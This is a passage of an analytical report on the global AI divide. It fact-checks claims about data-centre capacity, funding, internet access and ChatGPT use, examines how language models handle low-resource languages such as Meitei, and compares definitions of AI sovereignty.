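| Patent applications for generative AI, 2014–23 | 32% | 66% | about 2% |

Leaving China out widens the data-centre gap only slightly, from 16 to 1 to about 18 to 1, but it widens the gap in models from 33 to 1 to roughly 1,000 to 1. The latter ratio rests on just three models, two Indian and one Argentine, and a fourth would cut it by a quarter. Models per person is also an odd measure of access, because a billion people can use the same model. It indicates reasonably well where the leading developers are, and by that measure almost none are outside the rich countries and China.

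The gap is reversed for patent applications, where China is far ahead of all high-income countries combined. High-income countries produce 54% of research papers, only slightly more than the rest of the world, although their papers are cited more often. A speaker could have used these two figures from the same report to play down the divide.

### India's fifth of the world's data

Nandi also told the audience that India generates nearly a fifth of the world's data but has only 3% of global data-centre capacity. People in Indian business and government had been repeating versions of this claim for some time. *India generates 20% of the world's data, but only has 2%* (Das, 2024) quoted an Intel executive who put India's share of data centres at 2%. *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen, 2025) put its share of capacity at 1% in April 2025.

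The 3% that Nandi used also appears in the Indian government's Economic Survey for 2025–26, but as a share of the number of data centres. Kannan, in *Economic Survey 2025-26*, reported that the government took it from Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association. The figure is inconsistent with the survey's own counts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Generates 20% of Global Data but Hosts Just 3%*, the survey lists about 150 Indian centres out of more than 11,000 worldwide, which is about 1.4%. TelecomLive's *Beyond tax holidays* also gives 3% for capacity, but its estimate of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts out of more than 100 is at most 1.7%.

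The consultancy KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) gives a higher estimate, 2–3% of capacity in the 2026 financial year and about 5% by 2030. India's share was therefore between 1% and 3% when Nandi spoke, and he used the top of that range. A lower figure would not weaken his argument, because it would mean India's shortage was worse.

The claim that India generates a fifth of the world's data is harder to defend. None of these accounts explains how anyone measured it, and it isn't clear what "generating" data includes. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so the claim implies that the average Indian produces about as much data as the average person worldwide. That would be surprising, because internet traffic in lower-middle-income countries, India's group, came to around 100 gigabytes per person in 2023, against 1,400 in high-income countries. Traffic includes streamed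 films as well as data people produce, and Indians may use far more than is typical for their group. Still, the 20% figure is best treated as a talking point from an industry that wants to build more data centres.

### Does the Global South get less than 1% of AI funding?

AIFOD said in a July 2025 press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy, that the Global South gets less than 1% of global AI funding despite having 80% of the world's population. The release gave no source for this. Lorenzo Larini, a speaker at the Vienna summit that month, said that over $300 billion was invested in a single year and less than 1% of it reached the Global South.

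The World Bank's figures on start-ups contradict AIFOD's claim as worded. Low- and middle-income countries have received about 9% of venture capital in AI. Their share is under 2% without China, and it falls below 1% only when India is also excluded. But the remaining low- and middle-income countries have 48% of the world's people, not 80%. AIFOD seems to have combined a funding share that excludes China and India with a population that includes them.

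Larini's version may have used a wider definition of investment, such as one that includes what big companies spend on their own data centres, and the World Bank's running total doesn't show what happened in a single year. But Larini could have said accurately, and almost as strikingly, that nearly half of humanity lives in developing countries outside China and India, and that AI start-ups in those countries have received less than 1% of the money.

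### Electricity and internet access

The gap is most visible in models and start-ups, but most people in poor countries experience it through poor access to electricity and the internet. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), its first full study of AI in developing countries, found that 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024, and 68% had no consistent internet connection. These figures cover only rural schools in the worst-served region and only a single year, so they don't show whether the gap is closing. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in the region by 2030.

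The trend in internet access is clearer. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people online rose by two percentage points to 93% in high-income countries, by five points to 54% in lower-middle-income countries, and by three points to 27% in low-income countries. The gap between high-income and low-income countries therefore narrowed from 67 points to 66, and only because nearly everyone in high-income countries is already online.

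The World Bank estimated that 2.6 billion people were offline in 2024, 1.8 billion of them in rural areas. By October 2026 its estimate was 2.2 billion, according to China Daily's *AI can help bridge digital gap* (2026), a report from the World Bank and IMF annual meetings in Bangkok. The two estimates may be based on different methods, so it isn't certain that 400 million people came online in between.

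Mobile networks reach more than 98% of the world's population, so coverage is no longer the main obstacle to getting online. In lower-middle-income countries, 5G coverage rose from 6% to 35% in two years. Many people who are offline live within range of a signal but can't afford the service, lack a suitable device or don't know how to use one. A fixed broadband plan with five gigabytes of data cost 29% of an average monthly income in low-income countries in 2024, compared with less than 3% in upper-middle- and high-income countries.

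Among people who are online, the gap in connection quality is growing. The median speed of a fixed connection rose by more than half in high-income countries between 2023 and 2024, to 143 megabits per second, and stayed below 25 in the two poorer income groups. The World Bank also found that the gap in data use is widening. These gaps probably matter less for AI than for video, because a typed question to a chatbot uses very little data, but they are a bigger problem for a clinic that wants to send X-rays to a model on another continent.

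### Computing power

The gap in compute looks even larger for high-end machines. The TOP500 list ranks the world's most powerful known supercomputers, and in June 2025 high-income countries had 97% of its capacity. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1%. China's official share of 2% is almost certainly too low, as the World Bank acknowledges. Sub-Saharan Africa, with 16% of the world's people, had no machine on the list and 1% of co-location capacity.

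Unlike electricity or schooling, computing power can be rented from another country. A Ghanaian company can use a data centre in Ireland if it has a good internet connection and can pay. But trade figures suggest that poor countries rent very little. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud computing exports, lower-middle-income countries bought 2%, and low-income countries bought almost nothing. These statistics are rough, because they record exports of only $8.3 billion, about 4% of the revenue of the three biggest American cloud companies, and may miss sales through foreign subsidiaries.

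The World Bank doesn't give earlier shares of data-centre capacity, but current spending on construction makes the gap unlikely to narrow. The bank projects that five American companies will spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the yearly output of Thailand, the summit's host. Some of this spending will take place in developing countries. In the first seven months of 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft announced $130 billion of investments in 15 countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia. If KPMG's forecast for India is right, that country's share of capacity will also roughly double. None of this helps low-income countries much, where there are few customers and the power supply is poor.

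### Skills

In 2023, 66% of people in high-income countries had basic digital skills, compared with 21% in lower-middle-income countries and less than 5% in low-income ones. A chatbot reduces the need for some of these skills because it accepts ordinary language and can work by voice, but users still need to judge its answers. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, so the skills shortage starts well before any training in AI.

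In early 2025, the share of online job advertisements that mentioned AI skills was more than five times higher in high-income than in middle-income countries. Demand for these skills is growing faster in developing countries, but from a low base. Between 2021 and 2024, job advertisements asking for AI skills quadrupled in Kenya and rose by 16% in upper-middle-income countries, 11% in lower-middle-income countries and 2% in high-income countries.

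Many people who acquire the skills then move abroad. In Bangladesh and Nigeria, three to four times as many skilled people leave as arrive. Training more programmers may therefore help foreign employers before local ones, although some emigrants send money home or return with experience.

### Who uses AI

Researchers at the World Bank estimated ChatGPT use in April 2025 as a percentage of each group's internet users. These percentages leave out people who are offline, so they make the gap look smaller than it is. Multiplying each group's percentage by the share of its people who were online in 2024 gives an approximate figure for its whole population.

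| | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People online, 2024 | 93% | 81% | 54% | 27% |
| Internet traffic per person, 2023 | 1,400 GB | 400 GB | 100 GB | 5 GB |
| Basic digital skills, 2023 | 66% | 38% | 21% | under 5% |
| ChatGPT users among internet users, April 2025 | 24% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT users in the whole population (calculated) | 22% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

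Internet users in high-income countries were 34 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries. Among all people, the ratio was more than 100 to 1. The gap in data-centre capacity per person is even larger, at more than 400 to 1. The ChatGPT figures are too low to measure overall AI use in upper-middle-income countries, because these include China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT and people use Chinese chatbots.

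Middle-income countries do much better in total traffic. They accounted for half of all visits to ChatGPT within six months of its launch in November 2022, which the World Bank uses as its main evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. By mid-2025 their share was "over 40 percent", so it seems to have fallen while the total grew, though the World Bank doesn't mention this. The World Bank also reports that more than half the users of four big chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese DeepSeek) were in developing countries in 2025. That is plausible, since over 80% of the world's people live in those countries, and use per person could still be much lower there.

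Low-income countries' share of ChatGPT traffic shows little sign of growth. It was less than 1% in mid-2025, and the World Bank still gave it as "less than 1 percent" in October 2026. These figures are too imprecise to rule out growth, since the share could have doubled in between and stayed below 1%.

The smallest measured gap is among businesses. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed about 3,800 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. About a fifth of the small firms in the six developing countries used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States.

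But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers, and it included no low-income countries. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed, and nearly 90% work in businesses with fewer than ten people, so the survey missed most of the economy. The gaps were wider for more complex uses of AI than for chatbots. A shop that drafts advertisements with ChatGPT and a factory that plans production with its own model both count as adopters, but they are unlikely to benefit equally.

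### Will poorer countries catch up or fall further behind?

Nandi told the summit that the UN and the World Bank call the present course an "era of divergence", in which the divide could become permanent unless someone acts. UN official Tomas Lamanauskas gave a similar warning in October 2026, saying that unequal access to AI tools and infrastructure could increase global inequality, according to EconoTimes' *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* (2026). The World Bank is more hopeful than Nandi suggested. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a lifeline in the Bank's announcement *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), though the announcement also warns that AI could widen gaps between countries if governments do nothing.

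Optimists argue that new technologies now reach poorer countries faster. Lower-income countries adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after rich countries began using it. The delay was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT reached middle-income countries within months, because it runs on phones and networks that people already have. Countries can also profit from a technology without inventing it, and the inventors of earlier technologies did not always gain the most.

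This comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it is relative to older technologies. The older figures measure the delay until wide use, whereas the ChatGPT figure measures visits to a website by people who may have tried it once. The ChatGPT figure also covers middle-income countries, while the low-income countries that waited longest for electricity are again missing from the traffic. A fairer comparison would measure how long it takes for most firms or households in poorer countries to use AI regularly, a level of use that rich countries haven't reached yet either.

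A better argument for catching up is that AI supplies the expertise that poor countries lack most. They have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and training more takes decades. The World Bank estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries, while threatening far fewer with automation (4.5% against 14.2%). Some trials are encouraging. In Ghana, pupils who used an AI mathematics tutor by text message for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year's worth of learning over eight months, for about $5 each. If results like this hold up across whole school systems, they would be worth more to Ghana than developing a notable AI model.

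Other evidence suggests that the benefits go to those already ahead. An AI assistant on WhatsApp gave Kenyan small-business owners advice on stock, customers and advertising, but it helped only businesses that were already doing well, because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. In China, firms that were already highly productive and in well-equipped regions gained the most. But in several experiments with office workers in richer countries, the weakest performers improved most. The results may differ because employers give office workers defined tasks, while shopkeepers have to work out what the problem is.

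AI could also remove jobs that helped some countries grow. India and the Philippines built large industries by answering calls and processing documents for foreign companies. One big online freelance platform reported that work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. But some studies found no effect, and others suggested that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive. Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, argued at the Bangkok meetings that the greater danger for developing countries may be adopting AI too slowly to create new jobs.

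AI is forecast to raise economic growth more in rich countries than in poor ones. In the most optimistic scenario cited by the World Bank, AI raises yearly potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would fall from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates continued, developing economies would need about 56 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, instead of about 25. Because their populations are also growing faster, their income per person would catch up even more slowly, and in some countries it might stop catching up.

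Even a large AI boom need not make poor countries poorer. Compared with a world without AI, it could make them richer but leave them further behind rich countries, and much of the disagreement comes from people focusing on different effects. Higher income surely matters more to a farmer in Malawi than the income gap with Switzerland, but the gap does matter to a government that has to compete with rich countries for chips and engineers.

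It is unclear how much to trust such a scenario. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated more cautiously that AI would raise output by only about 1% in total over ten years, which would barely widen or narrow the gap. However, he made that estimate before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves.

The scenario also assumes that present patterns of use continue. About two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains comes from wider adoption in advanced economies, and most of the rest from their larger number of office jobs. Governments can influence adoption, so policy could change this part of the forecast. Middle-income countries such as India and Brazil, with many users and growing industries, have a reasonable chance of narrowing the gap. Low-income countries mostly lack the electricity and internet connections they would need to do the same. Of the more than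 80 countries that had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, Rwanda was the only low-income one.

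## Why do language models serve small languages and regions badly?

According to India Today NE's summary of his remarks, Haobam Joyremba told the summit that small regions without structured digital data are "virtually invisible" to mainstream large language models. He argued that this keeps their people from taking a full part in AI and adds to existing inequalities. It would also limit what AI can do for public services in Manipur, his home state.

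A model can serve a region badly by handling the local language poorly or by having too little information about the place in any language. "Structured digital data" suggests registers, maps and statistics. These would help more with local facts than with grammar, because models learn a language mostly from ordinary writing, such as news, books and web pages.

Manipur's main language is Meitei, also called Manipuri, which has about 1.8 million native speakers. The author chose it as an example because neither Indian newspaper mentions a particular language. Meitei has two scripts. The Bengali script mostly replaced the language's own script, Meetei Mayek, in the 18th century, but Meetei Mayek has since come back into use. Journalists' and editors' associations in Manipur agreed that Meitei newspapers would switch to it in January 2023.

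### How little text there is

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech from which a model can learn. Even Hindi is far behind English. FineWeb, an open collection of web text for training models, contains over 14 trillion English words, while its multilingual counterpart has about 11 billion words of Hindi, according to NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026), in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*. (NVIDIA is the American chip company, and AI4Bharat is an Indian research group.)

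Meitei has far less text than English. To train the small model for north-east India described in *NE-BERT*, Nyalang (2026) gathered 1.35 million Meitei sentences from government documents, news archives, educational materials and cultural texts. They contain roughly 28 million words, or about 15 per native speaker, while FineWeb has some 9,000 English words per English speaker. More Meitei text certainly exists than one researcher collected, but ten times as much would still leave a large gap.

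Nearly all Meitei text online is in the Bengali script. Google researchers found almost none in Meetei Mayek and at first assumed the script was archaic or rare, according to *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022). A model trained on the web therefore has very little text to learn from in Meetei Mayek, the script that Manipur is reviving.

### How tokenisers split rare scripts

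Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000. To make the list, developers usually start with bytes, the units computers use to store text. They take a large sample of writing, join the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, add the result to the list, and repeat. Common English words soon become single tokens.

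A character in an Indian script takes up three bytes. If the sample contains too little of that script, the tokeniser never joins those bytes, and each character becomes three tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) gives the example of a 37-character sentence in Odia, a language of eastern India. A tokeniser from the French company Mistral, with no Odia pieces on its list, splits the sentence into 99 tokens. Shravan's tokeniser, with a list of the same size, splits it into 21.

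Suppose a language needs four times as many tokens as English for the same content. AI companies usually charge by the token, so at $10 per million tokens, a health leaflet that takes 1,000 tokens in English costs one cent to generate in English and four cents in the other language. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can work with at once, is also limited to a fixed number of tokens, so a window of 100,000 tokens fits 100 such leaflets in English but only 25 in the other language. The user also waits about four times as long, because the model writes one token at a time.

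Real multipliers range from close to one to much more than four. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table shows how many tokens each language needed for every English token. Sarvam is an Indian AI company.

| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
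| Bengali | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Meitei (Bengali script) | 6.82 | 3.27 | 3.07 | 2.50 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The penalty for Meitei more than halved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose tokeniser OpenAI also used for GPT-5. But Meitei still needs nearly twice as many tokens as Bengali even when both are written in Bengali script, presumably because the joined pieces come from common Bengali words and seldom fit Meitei ones. Mizo, another language of north-east India, is written in Latin letters but still needs about twice as many tokens as English on every tokeniser tested.

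Meitei text that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat produced in the Meetei Mayek script took 7.59 tokens for each token of the English original on the tokeniser of Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download. Bengali took 1.22. A state government that uses Meetei Mayek, its own official script, could therefore pay several times more than one that writes in Bengali.

The effect on a budget depends heavily on the supplier. Arimbur and colleagues imagined a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, which would cost about $600 in English on GPT-4o. With their multiplier, the same chats in Meitei would cost about $1,840. On Sarvam-105B, they would cost about $95. The comparison leaves out the quality of the answers, which might justify the higher price.

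Developers can fix much of this if they want to. Sarvam's tokeniser needs 1.81 tokens per word for Santali, compared with 13.72 for GPT-4o's. Gemma 4 needs 2.65 times as many tokens for languages in the Ethiopic script as for English, compared with seven to nine times on other tokenisers, according to *The African Language Tax* (2026). But a model needs further training before it can use a new tokeniser, so speakers of a neglected language usually have to wait for the next model. A better tokeniser also makes text cheaper to process but doesn't give the model any more text to learn from.

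### Help from related languages

Models can partly make up for a lack of text in one language by using patterns learned from another, which is called transfer. Transfer works best between closely related languages. *IndicParam* (2025), a test of models in Indian languages with little digital text, suggests that models do relatively well in Rajasthani because it resembles Hindi.

Transfer can also make a model slip into the larger language. Tulu, a small language of southern India, is a neighbour of the much larger Kannada, and *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) counts stray Kannada words as a separate type of error. Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages*, had a similar problem with Bodo, which is unrelated to Hindi but shares its script. Google's Gemini sometimes produced Hindi-like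 text until they told it explicitly that the language was Bodo.

Meitei probably benefits less than most. Its relatives in the region, such as Mizo and Bodo, have little text. Bengali has plenty of text, but it belongs to a different language family.

### How large is the gap, and is it closing?

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three smaller AI models then scored how much of the meaning had survived. On difficult sentences, the average score was 0.88 out of 1 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Scores closely followed each language's share of web text.

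Maltese was the main exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of web text in the test. Burkert and colleagues suggest that it benefits from the curated translations and steady institutional support it receives as an official language of the European Union. This is encouraging for a language like Meitei, which has official status but few speakers, because a government can produce translations even if it can't increase the language's share of web text.

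The gap is narrowing. Between the earliest models in the test, from 2024, and those of mid-2026, the average score for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the nine highest-resource languages other than English rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in the low-resource group, and models released since June 2026 may do better. The gap narrowed partly because high-resource languages such as German have little room to improve, but a rise from 0.33 to 0.74 still makes the models more useful to someone who needs a letter translated.

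Other tests are less encouraging. On IndicParam, Gemini 2.5 answered 59.2% of questions correctly across a group of very low-resource Indian languages, and GPT-5 answered 45.1%. No model scored above 53% in Bodo or Santali. These low scores may be partly due to hard questions, because Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, scored almost the same in the very low-resource languages (37.6%) as in four better-supported ones including Gujarati and Marathi (37.9%).

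AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, also do worse outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven agents in ten languages and found success rates 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English. Larger models didn't have smaller gaps. Faulty translations of the tasks affected only about 6% of the cases, so they can't account for most of the difference. If governments start to use agents to process applications, this gap could matter more to them than errors in chat.

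Some performance gaps among the larger Indian languages have almost disappeared. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found that the strongest models' scores on a mathematics test varied by no more than about three points across twelve of these languages. The leading models' scores for following detailed instructions varied more, by roughly 9 to 12 points.

### Meitei's own results

Dhawan and colleagues measured how well Gemini 2.5 Flash translates Meitei in each script, giving it dozens of example translations every time. They scored the output from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a human translation. In development tests, translation from English into Meitei scored 62 in the Bengali script and 37 in Meetei Mayek. Translation from Meitei into English scored 68 and 53, respectively.

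The script causes some errors, since Gemini sometimes used Bengali letters when asked for Meetei Mayek, but how much it lowers overall quality is unclear. The development scores came from only 50 sentences per setting, and on the official test sentences the ranking of the two scripts reversed for translation into Meitei. The model also had more examples to draw on in the Bengali script, about 22,500 sentence pairs compared with 16,300.

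Few other results exist for Meitei. IndicParam doesn't cover it, and M-GATE accepts only languages with settled spelling and no unresolved debate over scripts, which would probably exclude Meitei. This rule makes it easier to agree on correct answers but leaves out languages in which models may perform worst. Without a test, a developer has no score to improve, and a health ministry can't tell whether a chatbot's advice in Meitei is safe.

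Even when a language has tests, the scores may be misleading. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that models' scores on a popular multilingual mathematics test closely followed their scores on an English one and had almost no relation to users' ratings. A model could improve its score by getting better at mathematics, without getting better at Thai. The comparison involved only six models, but it is a good reason not to treat every gain on a multilingual test as progress in a language.

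Many tests are also translated from English, and translation can change the correct answer. If the word "except" is lost from a question that asks "Scientists do all of the following except", a model that correctly answers the translated question is marked wrong. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used AI to translate such questions and check the translations. Native speakers then reviewed a sample that had passed the automatic check and judged only 73% of it valid.

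### Do people use AI less as a result?

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to Joyremba's view that people gain less from AI where their language is missing. The paper uses Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and other economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

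Most of that difference is associated with income, electricity, internet access and age. After allowing for these, Misra and colleagues estimated that language lowered use by 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of these countries' level of use. The estimate is uncertain. That share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 38%, and using two of the three alternative methods they tried, they could not quite rule out zero effect. They found no significant change in the gap from 2024 to 2025.

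The study assigns one dominant language to each country, which hides regions like Manipur. It classes India as medium-resource and Nigeria and Kenya as high-resource, although many Nigerians and Kenyans mainly speak languages other than English. The effect on a Meitei speaker who knows little English or Hindi could be much larger than the national figures suggest. The data cover individual users, so Joyremba's claim about governments remains untested.

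### Knowing the language and knowing the place

Knowing a language is separate from knowing the region where it is spoken, so a model could write perfect Meitei and still invent a land law, recommend a crop that doesn't suit Manipur's hills or confuse two villages. If the state's records were online, a model could answer questions about Manipur well in English without knowing any Meitei.

IndicQuest, a test of facts about India, gives a rough idea of how much models lose to missing local knowledge and how much to language. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran it on ten models that anyone can download. The best scored 74 out of 100 in English and 66 in Indian languages, so it lost 26 points to missing knowledge and only about 8 more when the language changed. One of the smaller models fell from 53 in English to 28 in Indian languages. Local knowledge is the bigger problem for the strongest models, but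 language is still a serious one for the cheaper models that a small state is more likely to run. Facts about a single district are probably scarcer than facts about India as a whole.

The two problems also need different remedies. More Meitei stories and conversations would improve a model's Meitei, but they wouldn't provide information about who owns a field. The state has to digitise its records and keep them up to date. An official can then include the relevant documents with each question instead of retraining the model. The documents take up space in the context window, so this works better with English records than with Meitei ones. It doesn't work at all where the land register exists only on paper, which is the part of the problem that Joyremba's phrase describes best.

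### Collecting speech and text

The most direct way to get missing language data is to pay people to speak and write. IndicVoices, one of the larger Indian projects, recorded 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 22 languages, according to *BhashaSutra* (2026). Speech is especially useful for Meitei because many people can't read the Meetei Mayek script, and with a voice assistant they wouldn't have to choose a script.

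Good recordings make speech recognition much more accurate. *Monsoon* (Banga, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of unscripted conversations in 50 languages, with transcripts corrected through five levels of human review. It analyses seven of the languages, with 3,500 hours of recordings each. In tests of conversation, speech-recognition software trained on these recordings had error rates 20 to 44 percentage points lower than the same software trained on public data.

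Few small languages will get 3,500 hours of audio. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes a 90-day project in Bangladesh that covered 42 minority languages with 16 collectors and 77 speakers. It produced about 107 hours of audio in 40 languages, or under three hours and about two speakers per language. That is a valuable start for languages that had almost nothing, but two people can't represent the accents, ages and dialects of a whole community. The speakers also responded to Bengali prompts, so the recordings may miss what people would talk about unprompted.

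### Translated and synthetic text

Machine translation can produce text much faster. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated English documents into 22 Indian languages and released 2.8 trillion tokens, including 11.2 million documents in Meitei. Nyalang's whole Meitei collection is tiny in comparison, so a model trained on both would learn most of its Meitei from machine translations.

A translation model first wrote the Meitei text in the Bengali script because its output was less stable when it wrote long texts in Meetei Mayek. A fixed table then converted the letters to Meetei Mayek, but some names stayed in Latin letters, and in places several Bengali letters became the same Meitei letter. Another AI model checked the results, but NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had not yet established how well its judgement agrees with that of native speakers. A model trained on millions of documents that repeat the same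 errors could learn bad Meitei.

They also didn't test whether the Meitei text helps. In twelve larger languages, a mixture of translated and natural text beat a mixture of existing public data by 8.0 points on school mathematics, but by only 1.3 points on questions from Indian exams. In a separate Punjabi experiment, adding translated text raised the exam score by up to 7 points and the mathematics score by 13. These results, each from a single training run, fit the idea that translation helps a model use skills it already has in another language but does less for local knowledge, since English web pages rarely discuss Indian district courts.

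### Who controls the data?

Joyremba warned at the summit that models leave out small regions, and also that foreign companies extract data from those regions. These complaints are in tension, because a community has to let the companies have its text and speech if their models are to include it.

Nyalang released the north-eastern collection under a licence that lets anyone use it, including commercially, as long as they give credit. This gives Meitei the best chance of appearing in future models, but a foreign company could also build a paid service from the material without paying anyone in Manipur. A stricter licence could require payment or forbid some uses, but large developers might then skip the language, since it brings them few customers.

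Communities can at least influence what goes into a collection. *AdiBhashaa* (2025) is a community-curated set of 80,000 sentences in four Indian tribal languages (Bhili, Mundari, Gondi and Santali) on subjects such as schooling, health and government information. But the sentences are translations from Hindi, and choosing or checking them doesn't give a community ownership of the result. Real control would include the right to refuse a use, withdraw recordings and share in any income. Sacred songs or knowledge of medicinal plants may need such protection more than news articles do. A national model would raise the same questions about control, because a minority may trust its own government no more than it trusts Google.

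### Does AI erode languages or help preserve them?

Delegates in Bangkok also discussed "digital colonisation", a term that India Today NE used for licence fees flowing abroad, neglected local needs and the erosion of cultural identities. The worry about language is plausible. If students in Imphal get better answers in English or Hindi, they have a reason to ask in those languages. They then write less Meitei, so later models have less Meitei text to learn from and the gap in quality grows.

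No one seems to have measured such a shift. Schools, jobs and television drew people towards larger languages long before chatbots, so it would be hard to separate AI's effect. A subtler risk is that people keep using their language but read more and more machine-written text in it. Such text could make a small language more like its neighbour, as with the stray Kannada words in Tulu and the Hindi-like Bodo.

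Supporters of AI can reply that it gives people new ways to use and record their languages. The Bangladeshi project's recordings come with phonetic transcriptions, which linguists could use even if the languages die out. For Meitei, conversion software could make two centuries of writing in the Bengali script readable to people who learned only Meetei Mayek at school. Converting from Bengali script to Meetei Mayek is also easier than the reverse, because Meetei Mayek has fewer letters and its spelling is less ambiguous.

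However, an archive won't keep a language in daily use. For that, Meitei speakers need to be able to use it for ordinary tasks, such as asking a clinic about a medicine or applying for a permit. AI could make this easier, since a small state can't afford human translators in every office. But if an office adopted a system that works well only in English, people would have one more reason not to use Meitei outside the home.

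## What is AI sovereignty, and is it worth its cost?

The speakers in Bangkok agreed that developing countries needed sovereignty but meant different things by it. Dip Nandi divided it into data, economic and cultural sovereignty. He wanted AI that works in local languages, addresses local problems and brings in money that stays in the country. According to The American Bazaar, he cited a UN projection that the AI market will reach nearly $5 trillion within the decade and asked how much of that would remain in the countries represented in the room.

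Mikael Loefstrand spoke only about data and treated control as an engineering problem. He had three tests: visibility (a country can check how others access and process its data), enforceability (it can technically prevent misuse and copying) and reversibility (it can move or delete the data, or leave the supplier, without disrupting public services). In the published account, Vikrant Bhatnagar did not define AI sovereignty, but he said that autonomy and cooperation reinforce each other only if strong international frameworks guide them.

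Nandi listed what a country might want from sovereignty, while Loefstrand described how to check whether it has any. A ministry with an American supplier could pass all three of Loefstrand's tests and still send every fee abroad for a chatbot that speaks no local language. A national company could meet Nandi's criteria on language and profits but tie the ministry to a contract it can't leave. Loefstrand's version is more useful to an official because a system can clearly fail it.

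Researchers disagree about the term too. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough operational autonomy over data, compute, model adaptation and safety controls. Its four pillars are data, compute, models and norms, which include regulation and ethical guidelines. Regulation has no obvious place in Nandi's three dimensions, but unlike Nandi's dimensions, the four pillars have no obvious place for profits.

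*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, distinguishes "harder" and "softer" versions of sovereignty. The harder version requires every component to be domestic, which most countries can't afford. In the softer version, a government keeps some control over its dependence on others, but may feel safer than it is because its suppliers still have more leverage. HAI proposes that a country should be able to choose its dependencies and change them when necessary. This is close to Loefstrand's reversibility, but extends it from data to all dependencies.

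*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means reducing risks through alliances and a wider choice of suppliers. Bhatnagar would probably agree. The paper's publishers, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Brussels think tank CEPS, both list Google and Microsoft as donors. Such companies would lose business if countries built their own AI, so the recommendation suits them. But it is based on the finding that almost no country could build everything itself, which is easy to check against the supply chain.

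### Who controls which layer

Researchers often call this supply chain the AI stack, because each layer runs on the ones below it. A country can control one layer and rent another.

| Layer | What control would take | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Enough reliable power from the country's own grid | Most richer countries, but few low-income ones |
| Chips | Designs, factories, and the machines and materials to run them | Mainly American designers and Taiwanese factories, with China building its own industry |
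| Data centres | Sites, owners, staff and spare parts | The United States and China, by a wide margin |
| Data | Digital records, rules on access, and the keys that unlock them | Governments and companies that collect the data, and sometimes their cloud suppliers |
| Models | A copy of the model that the country can run and change | American and Chinese developers, and anyone able to run an open-weight model |
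| Applications | Ownership of the procedures and code, and staff who can change them | A mixture of local firms, governments and foreign suppliers |
| Law | Rules, inspectors and the means to make suppliers obey | Every state on paper, but mainly large markets in practice |

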